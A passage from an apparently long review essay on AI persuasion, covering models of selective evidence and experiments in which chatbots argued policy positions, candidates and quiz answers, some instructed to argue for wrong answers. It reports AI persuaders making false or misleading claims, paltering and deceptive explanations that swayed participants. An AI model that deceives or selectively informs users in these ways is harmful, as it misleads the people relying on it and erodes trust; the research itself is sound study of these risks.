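In one set of simulations, twenty scientists ran trials of ten patients each, and B worked 55% of the time. B will fail more often than it works in about 26% of such trials by chance, so once all twenty scientists are testing B, the propagandist has about five real trials to pass on in each round. By the time every scientist was more than 99% sure that B was better, the policymakers had become convinced of the opposite, though less so if they listened to more of the scientists. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

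Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. In each round, on average, the scientists' reports multiply a policymaker's belief in B by a number above 1, and the propagandist's reports multiply it by a number below 1. If the product of the two numbers is below 1, the belief falls.

The propagandist does best when misleading results are common. They become rarer as trials get larger. With 100 patients in each trial instead of ten, B would do worse than A's rate about 13% of the time, and with 1,000 patients less than one time in a thousand. They are also rarer when the difference between the treatments is bigger. If B worked 70% of the time, it would look worse than A in only about 5% of ten-patient trials. Adding more scientists often helps the propagandist if policymakers keep listening to the same number of them, because he gets more trials to choose from. A long scientific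 debate also helps him when he is winning.

He can also run his own trials, which should be as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. A single trial of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B and leave him with nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues think sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, since it is cheaper and harder to detect.

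Someone who doesn't mean to mislead can have a similar effect. In another version of the model, policymakers hear only from a journalist, who tries to be fair by reporting one result on each side in every round. The policymakers' beliefs still approach the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picks two results at random, and never faster. A chatbot that cites one study for a claim and one against it, whatever the balance of the research, may slow its users' progress toward the truth in the same way.

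The model makes things easier for the propagandist in two ways. First, policymakers can hear about the same trial from both a scientist and the propagandist, and they count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. Second, and more importantly, the policymakers never account for the propagandist's selection of evidence. Weatherall and colleagues call them rational, which is true only in the sense that it was true of the reader who ended at 0.6%. They suggest that policymakers could adjust for filtered evidence, but leave it to later work to test how well that would work.

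### When rival advocates protect the audience

The obvious remedy is to hear from the other side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when this works, assuming advocates can withhold evidence but not fake it.

A sophisticated audience may not need a second advocate. If they know what evidence could exist and what the advocate wants, they can assume that anything he withholds is bad for his case, so he gains nothing by withholding it. The reader who knew there were twenty studies reasoned this way.

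An unsophisticated reader takes the evidence at face value. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advocates is not generally enough to protect her, but that it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) summarises a related result, that advocates reveal all the evidence if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. Suppose the chemical's manufacturer shows the reader the six reports of no harm, and a group campaigning for a ban shows her the fourteen reports of harm. She can still reach 99.9% confidence that the chemical is harmful by multiplying her odds for every study she sees, even if she knows nothing about anyone's motives.

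Experiments test whether opposing AI advocates help real readers, but even in theory they can fail to help, most simply for lack of space. If each side has room for only six studies, the reader sees six for each side and her belief stays at 50%. Knowing both sides' strategies doesn't help her, because each could have found six studies just as easily if the truth were the opposite. This is why Gentzkow and Kamenica have to assume that no advocate can drown out the others.

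The outcome also depends on what each advocate can reveal. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works, but not their rival's. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If only one reveals its results, it sells to 20%, because most of the consumers who always buy learn that its drug won't work well for them and switch to the rival. Both companies therefore keep quiet, although each would sell to 34% if both revealed their results. If they could publish results about each other's drugs, all the results could become public.

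A third difficulty is that an advocate may have no evidence, which makes silence hard to interpret. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) studied advocates who may be uninformed, where nobody can prove that an advocate is hiding something. If disclosing evidence is costly, each advocate discloses less when another is present, and adding an advocate can leave the audience worse off, even if the two are on opposite sides. If hiding evidence is costly, because of fines or damage to a reputation, each discloses more when another is present, and the audience always gains. With neither cost, a new advocate adds evidence without changing what the others disclose. Presenting evidence through a chatbot costs its operator very little, so whether a rival makes the operator more open may depend on whether anyone punishes concealment.

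*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends this kind of theory to people who use several AI providers. It assumes that the differences between the providers' interests and the user's roughly cancel out. That might be true of rival political campaigns, but it would not be true of chatbots that all flatter their users.

### How well the models fit a chatbot conversation

The gardener's conversation meets some of these models' assumptions and breaks others.

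| Assumption | Where it matters | In a chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The persuader says nothing false | All of these models, apart from some of the simulations of sycophancy | Often fails |
| The persuader must report every result | Bayesian persuasion | Fails, since a chatbot can leave things out |
| The audience knows the persuader's aim and method | Bayesian persuasion; the sophisticated audience | Usually fails, since the operator's instructions are hidden |
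| The audience takes what it sees as a fair sample | Selective sharing | Probably close for many users |
| The audience also hears from the scientists | Selective sharing | Fails if she relies on the chatbot alone |
| An opponent with access to the same evidence gets a full hearing | Competing advocates | Fails unless she looks for one |

The assumption that persuaders say nothing false did not hold in the quiz experiment by Jones and colleagues. AI persuaders made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but true ones in 37%. Among human and AI persuaders together, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones. The persuaders were free to lie, so the result does not show what they would do if they had to tell the truth, but it does suggest that they had little need to rely on paltering (misleading people with true statements). Raters also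 agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, which makes paltering harder to monitor.

There is some evidence that people treat partial information as if it were complete. *The illusion of information adequacy* reports a preregistered experiment in which some of the 1,261 participants received all the information about a hypothetical decision and others received about half. Both groups thought they had about the same proportion of the information they needed, and which half the second group saw strongly influenced their decisions. This hypothetical decision did not involve toxicology, but people who know less about a subject would seem even less likely to notice what is missing.

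Real people do not update as smoothly as the readers in these models. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their beliefs after each message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then went part of the way back. A real gardener's belief is therefore unlikely to fall from 50% to 0.6% in six even steps. The models are a better guide to when selection misleads people than to how much it changes their beliefs.

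These models also leave out that a chatbot user, unlike a policymaker reading a pamphlet, can ask how many studies there are and how many found harm. A chatbot that could not lie would have to give the numbers or avoid the question. If it answers that many studies have found no harm, that is true, but the user should notice that it hasn't said how many found harm.

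## Experiments on policy opinions and the accuracy of what AI says

In most of the models of selective evidence, persuaders never say anything false. Real AI persuaders often do, so some researchers have counted their claims and checked how many are true. The largest such project is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for which Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They used the standard before-and-after design, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. In more than 91,000 conversations, the language models made 466,769 fact-checkable claims.

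### What makes a model more persuasive

Using larger models and tailoring arguments with personal data, two common fears about AI persuasion, had fairly small effects in the 2025 experiments. The average AI set-up moved people's opinions by 9.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points, and giving it information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added about 0.4.

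The model's instructions affected persuasion more than personal data did. Models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points. Models prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, more than with any other prompt. Some psychological techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

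Training mattered too. Using a reward model to choose between drafts added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which outsiders can download and retrain. With this method, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The method added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. But the companies' own training made a big difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

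### More claims and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the claims and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the AI's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

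Several of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o in place of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 points, which could be chance | +4.9 points |
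| Open models with ten times the computation | +1.8 points | Higher |

The prompt to use facts had the same drawback. Under that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. But persuasiveness and accuracy can rise together (last row of the table). When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

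The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in the average set-up, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages suggests that each participant read roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 and 1 in the average set-up. Whether that leaves someone better informed depends on which claims they believe and remember.

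Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a cause of the extra persuasion. When they told a Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their set-ups, for a given total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the co-author David Rand said that lies are not more compelling than truth.

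If so, an operator can unintentionally spread false claims by asking for more facts than the model can reliably supply. The models in these experiments are now old, and the percentages may be very different for current ones.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If the number of claims matters so much, AI should have a large advantage over people, who type much more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using newer models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The AI and human persuaders argued for the same ten British policies, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person.

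| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
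| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policies themselves and earned more if they did well against the AI. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The table's figure for the AI's lead after coaching comes from an analysis of each study separately. In that analysis, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching, so the gap narrowed by more than the table suggests.) No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

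The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. Under the limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The AI's advantage in these conversations therefore seems to come from how much it can write and how quickly, with little sign that it argues better sentence for sentence.

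In a separate experiment, the AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. These sums are small, and earlier research suggests that information-heavy conversations are more effective at changing opinions than at prompting political action.

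### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Between five and ten months after the contests with human persuaders, 2,782 people rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

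The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that people were not simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for months. But the other 11 points disappeared, and the follow-up can't show how much of that was real persuasion that wore off and how much was politeness or inattention. It also doesn't show what people remembered. Someone might keep a slightly different opinion of a policy after forgetting every claim that led to it, including the false ones, and so be unable to check them.

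### Whether people notice false claims

The argument against trusting AI persuaders relies on the premise that lay readers can't tell a persuasive case for a true claim from one for a false claim. Three results from the 2026 experiments support this premise, at least for individual statements.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of human persuader or AI model. The average number of fact-checkable claims in a group accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (an R² of 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Leaving out the false claims therefore made the prediction worse, when it should have improved it if true claims were responsible for most of the persuasion. With only 13 groups, one or two unusual models could account for much of this difference. But Hackenburg and colleagues also report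 that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

After each conversation, participants rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Mistakes by the automated fact-checker probably make the correlation look somewhat weaker than it is. But they would have to be very common to hide a strong relationship, and a similar fact-checker agreed well with professionals in the 2025 experiments.

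People also felt that they had learned more when their partner made more claims. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with this feeling as accurate ones, so the feeling is poor evidence that people learned something.

These experiments don't show that people can't spot false claims when they try, because participants had little reason to look anything up during a 14-minute chat about a policy someone else had chosen. A gardener worried about cancer might check more carefully, but she would know less about tumour rates in mice than the average voter knows about housing or schools.

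### Why more claims might persuade more

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, predicted persuasion in both sets of experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for this but say their data can't distinguish between them.

The simplest explanation is that each claim moves people a little and the effects add up. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, slowing down the AI in the 2026 experiments, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points, but the drop was 4.2 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones.

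Another possibility is that most claims have no effect on a given person and a few have a large effect, so a longer list is more likely to include one that works. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of convincing a particular reader. The chance that at least one will convince her is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. This would explain why later claims add less. However, if people differed greatly in which claims convinced them, information about the person should help the AI choose, and in the 2025 experiments it helped very little. Age, politics and a short written explanation may just be the wrong information to use.

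Finally, people may take a large number of facts as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. This would explain why false claims work as well as true ones. It also fits the AI's larger lead over human persuaders among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). But psychologists generally expect opinions formed with little thought to fade faster, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

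Whether a reader is being reasonable depends on which of these explanations is right. If the effects of claims add up, she may be treating each claim as a separate piece of evidence, as Bayes' rule would recommend if the claims were true and a fair sample. She then makes the same mistake as the reader who saw only the six studies that found no harm. If one claim convinces her, the question is whether that claim is true and relevant. If the number of facts impresses her, she is relying on a sign of expertise that, like an expert's style, means much less when it comes from a chatbot.

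None of the three explains well why the slowed-down AI, which made about 12 claims per conversation, did no better than the coached debaters. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. Perhaps they chose better claims, or had some other advantage that made up for having fewer. Speed could matter too, because long, immediate replies give people less time to think of objections, and slowing down the AI changed both the speed and the length of its replies.

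### Whether conversation adds anything

Other experiments varied the form or content of the AI's case. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 argue against Americans' existing views on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants read one message, either a general one or one written for someone with their background. The rest had a six-turn conversation, in which the AI either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds.

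Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither conversation nor personalisation was clearly more effective than the single general message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. The motivational interview, the only method in which the AI supplied no arguments or information of its own, was often the least effective and did not significantly change opinions on immigration. People who became more moderate did not generally come to see their opponents as more reasonable.

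In the 2025 British experiments, by contrast, conversation was more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more.

The number of claims might explain the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues compared one-sentence summaries of what the AI had argued and found that the core arguments were much the same in every format. Their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, while the British ones averaged nine. If conversations persuade mainly because they let the AI make more claims, a short conversation that repeats the arguments of a single message should persuade little better than the message does. But the two projects also differed in country, issues and prompts, and nobody has used the same method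 to count the claims in both.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether facts matter. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates. In Canada and Poland, they told some of the models not to use facts or evidence. The share of participants who said they would vote for the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points after a normal conversation, but by only 2.5 points after one without facts. For his opponent, Mark Carney, and for both Polish candidates, removing the facts made no significant difference to how people said they would vote. Facts therefore seem to help in some cases, but an AI can persuade voters without them.

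### When one side's claims are less accurate

In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues also found that the AI was much less accurate when arguing for Donald Trump than for Kamala Harris. They used another AI system, Perplexity, to rate each message's accuracy from 0 to 100. Under their statistical model, the first pro-Harris message scored about 88 on average and the first pro-Trump message about 53. By the fourth message, the gap had mostly closed, with scores of about 92 and 83. Lin and colleagues also had twelve other AI models write opening messages to the same participants and found a similar gap.

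The less accurate side still persuaded people. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI than after talking to the pro-Trump AI. The corresponding difference for Trump was 2.2 points, and the margins of error overlap. The AI was instructed to be truthful, but Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that such instructions do not prevent "uneven inaccuracies". Even when both sides' AIs get the same instruction, one side's audience can hear much more misinformation than the other's.

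To test whether the fact-checker was biased against Trump, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its evaluations to a panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the panel agreed with each of the 80, but it saw the evaluations before judging them, which may have made agreement more likely. Perplexity's ratings of a separate set of news articles also closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

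A more serious problem is that the ratings cover more than factual accuracy. One message praised Harris's transparency and ethical leadership, and another praised Trump's integrity. Both scored 0, partly because the fact-checker considered them biased. The fact-checker gave 75 to a message that correctly reported Trump's promise to protect Social Security and Medicare, because the message left out his earlier contradictory statements. But it gave 95 to an account of a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains, even while noting that the account was slanted. Penalising omissions makes sense, since paltering can mislead people as badly as lying, but the scores are hard to interpret when the fact-checker does so inconsistently. The British method of rating claims one by one has the opposite weakness, because it gives full marks to a misleading selection of true claims.

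### What these experiments cannot show

People can read only accurate claims and still form a false belief, as the gardener who looked up four real studies did. Policy statements have no agreed correct answer, so checking the AI's claims cannot show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. To measure that, researchers would have to ask separately about the facts behind each policy, and know the answers.

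The experiments also paid people to have conversations they might otherwise have avoided. Participants in the 2025 experiments needed to send only two messages to get their fee and sent seven on average, so many were probably interested. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that 14-minute written debates about policy are easy to reproduce outside a paid survey, and they point out that how often people encounter persuasion may matter more than how strong it is. It is less clear how payment affects people's resistance to false claims. Someone with a personal stake in a question might read more critically, or might be more easily frightened. (In experiments on covert persuasion over several weeks, people do not even know that the chatbot is trying to change their minds.)

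Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, but they still moved toward whichever candidate it supported. This suggests that, like participants in the conspiracy experiment, they did not fully allow for the AI's assigned side. It also suggests that warning people about a persuader's aim offers limited protection, although this is not a clean test of how people update factual beliefs, because voting intentions also depend on values.

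Researchers can randomly decide whether someone talks to an AI, which model she gets and what instructions it has. The difference in average opinion between the groups then shows the effect of being given one conversation rather than another, but not which part of the conversation caused it. An instruction to use facts, for example, also changes a model's tone, the length of its messages and the topics it raises. The reader can also affect how many claims the AI makes. If she is starting to agree with it, she may ask more questions and receive more claims in reply, so persuasion would be causing the claims. Comparing average opinions for different prompts avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of the claims from the effects of the other changes a prompt makes.

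The evidence that people respond to false claims as readily as true ones comes mostly from comparing conversations that also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of the claims, researchers would have to randomly add or remove them, or swap true ones for false ones of the same length, while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. The closest these experiments came was telling a Llama model to make things up, which hardly changed how often it did so.

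## Experiments on questions with a known right answer

Quiz questions, unlike policy questions, have known right answers, so researchers can measure accuracy separately from persuasion. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers chose the answer that the AI argued for 67.5% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show how the AI affected accuracy. Quiz takers got 82.4% of questions right when the AI argued for right answers and 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones.

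### Paid persuaders in a quiz

The experiment had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took the quiz and 354 tried to persuade them. The quiz takers could earn money, and so could the human persuaders if a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help. The rules banned web searches.

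Many of the questions were fairly easy. Some were true-or-false trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others offered a made-up alternative, such as Port Alba in place of Port Vila as the capital of Vanuatu. The rest were forecasts, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper on a given day. For the forecasts, Claude had to treat the outcome it thought more likely as the right answer, which probably explains why quiz takers followed its "right" advice 88.6% of the time but scored only 82.4%.

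Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers followed humans 85.1% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 35.4% when they argued for the wrong one. They followed Claude 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer. In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the earlier experiment on the question types that both experiments shared. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

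| Persuader | Correct answers without a persuader | When it argued for the right answer | When it argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 (different questions) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

The last column shows quiz takers' accuracy when the persuader is equally likely to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers did no better with such a persuader than alone, and they did somewhat worse with DeepSeek. For them to do as well as they did alone, Claude would have to argue for the right answer about 55% of the time and DeepSeek about 68%.

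Whether these results show a truth advantage depends on how one measures it. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against it, so in absolute terms it moved more people toward falsehood. But unaided quiz takers got only about 30% of questions wrong, so accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 out of 29.8) and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 out of 70.2). By that measure, the truth had an advantage of nearly two to one. The likely reason is that many quiz takers knew the right answer, such as that Orwell wrote *1984*, and it is harder to talk people out of something they know than to correct them when they are guessing.

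Knowing some of the answers also seems to have helped quiz takers judge the AI. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly a point of that lead with each question, mainly because quiz takers became less willing to follow it when it argued for wrong answers. After a question on which they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Part of this drop may come from stubborn people, who might resist Claude both then and later, but stubbornness is unlikely to be the whole explanation because Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders.

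They also looked for features of Claude's writing that might explain its lead. The best candidate was words such as "definitely" and "completely", because Claude used them more than people did and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them. But this analysis was exploratory, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

### Adding an explanation to a wrong answer

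People might accept a wrong answer because of the reasons given for it, or just because an AI gave it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate these causes. In it, 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, wrongly about half the time, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the label, while others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, now a very old model.

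Danry and colleagues estimate that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a wrong explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, less than half as much as the label alone.

Wrong explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point toward the truth but three points away from it, so this difference doesn't show that falsehoods are inherently more convincing.

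Explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when their statements, even if true, would not have supported the label. A reader can notice this flaw without knowing any of the facts. The flaw made no significant difference for true headlines.

An answer key can be wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, also describes a group who rated trivia. One of its printed examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes as deceptive an explanation that the boxes are bright orange so that people can find them after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact orange, so the key would count people as deceived for believing a correct explanation. The main results don't depend on this item, but the same mistake would be easier to make, and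 harder to notice, on a question about toxicology.

In these experiments, researchers chose the AI's answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, instead had GPT-4o make its own predictions and explain them. Their 320 participants judged 20 cases each, such as whether a pupil had passed a course, and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right about 70% of the time. People followed it more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong. An explanation can therefore make people rely on an AI too much even when nobody intends to deceive them. Prompting the AI to be extremely persuasive didn't increase reliance further.

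### Learning whether to trust an adviser

People have little chance to judge how good an adviser is in a single conversation, so Jones and colleagues tested whether they learn to do so over several. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. The questions were harder than those in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

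Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. In some groups, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, which Jones and colleagues call feedback. The AI advisers were allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct".

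One question concerns a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Is the jar half full on day 5 or day 9? Suppose a student answered day 9 with 95% confidence. In the third experiment, the fifth conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. If that was the sourdough question, the AI had to argue for day 5, the wrong answer. By chance alone, the student would switch about 2.5% of the time, since (1 − 0.95)/2 = 0.025.

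A good way for her to test the AI's case is to ask what happens on day 6. If the jar is half full on day 5 and the starter doubles, the jar is full on day 6, which contradicts the question. The AI often couldn't answer this. It conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend day 5, and those concessions made up almost half of all concessions by AI advisers in the four experiments.

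Other false answers were much easier to defend. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the water. It falls. In the canoe, a 10-kilogram rock displaces 10 litres of water, because a floating canoe displaces water equal in weight to its load. On the bottom, the rock displaces only its own volume, perhaps 4 litres. But an adviser could say that the water must rise because the rock now takes up space in the pool, and someone who doesn't know the physics would see nothing wrong with that. Only 19% of students in the trial run answered correctly. A false claim about a weedkiller is more like the canoe example than the sourdough one, because nothing in the question itself would show that the claim is false.

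### What feedback changed

The table shows how often people switched to the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | People | Feedback? | Fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
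| 3 | 106 students | Yes | One they were sure about and had right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | One they were sure about and had right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults | Yes | One they were sure about, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

(The third experiment had 420 students in all, including those who got hints in place of conversations. The fourth also had a group with human advisers.)

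People who got feedback followed advisers with good records much more than those with bad ones, but the record made no detectable difference without feedback. In the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser even did better than the always-right one, by 48% to 38%, though a gap of that size could easily be chance.

In the third experiment, the AI's final advice was always false, so the 67% gave up a correct answer, of which they had been about 95% sure on average, because it conflicted with advice from an AI that had been right every time before. Trusting the AI was reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, estimates the chance that an adviser with four successes in four attempts will be right again as (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. Meanwhile, feedback had just shown these students that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. The AI misled them because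 the experimenters had switched it to giving false advice. An operator could exploit a gardener's trust in the same way.

People reacted less sensibly to bad records. The same rule gives an adviser that has been wrong four times a 17% chance of being right next time, so when there are only two possible answers, people do best to pick the one it argues against. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of people who had seen the adviser fail four times still followed its advice on a question they were unsure about.

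The design partly explains why people learned so little without feedback. Each participant had confidently answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. An always-right adviser agreed with her two correct answers and disagreed with the other two, while an always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Either way, she saw two agreements and two disagreements, and because she felt sure of all four answers, she could tell which adviser she had only from its arguments. Jones and colleagues note that earlier experiments, in which advisers gave numbers or simple choices, did find some learning without feedback. In everyday life, people's confident beliefs may be right more than half the time, which would make an adviser's disagreement with them more informative.

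The arguments carried some information, but participants made little use of it when judging the adviser. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But people who had just resisted several false claims were about as likely as anyone else to accept the next one. In the quiz, by contrast, people who held out against Claude trusted it less afterwards. Perhaps people blame the adviser for a disagreement only when they are certain of the answer, as many quiz takers were about *1984*.

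Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely to explain the always-wrong adviser's false statements, though the adviser had been instructed to mislead them. The difference matters because an AI that is honestly wrong about the canoe may still be reliable on toxicology, while one that misleads on purpose deserves no trust on either subject.

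Trust in the AI also started high. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before participants knew anything about the AI's record, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. A good record could not raise that figure much, so feedback worked mostly by lowering trust in bad advisers.

### Hints and human advisers

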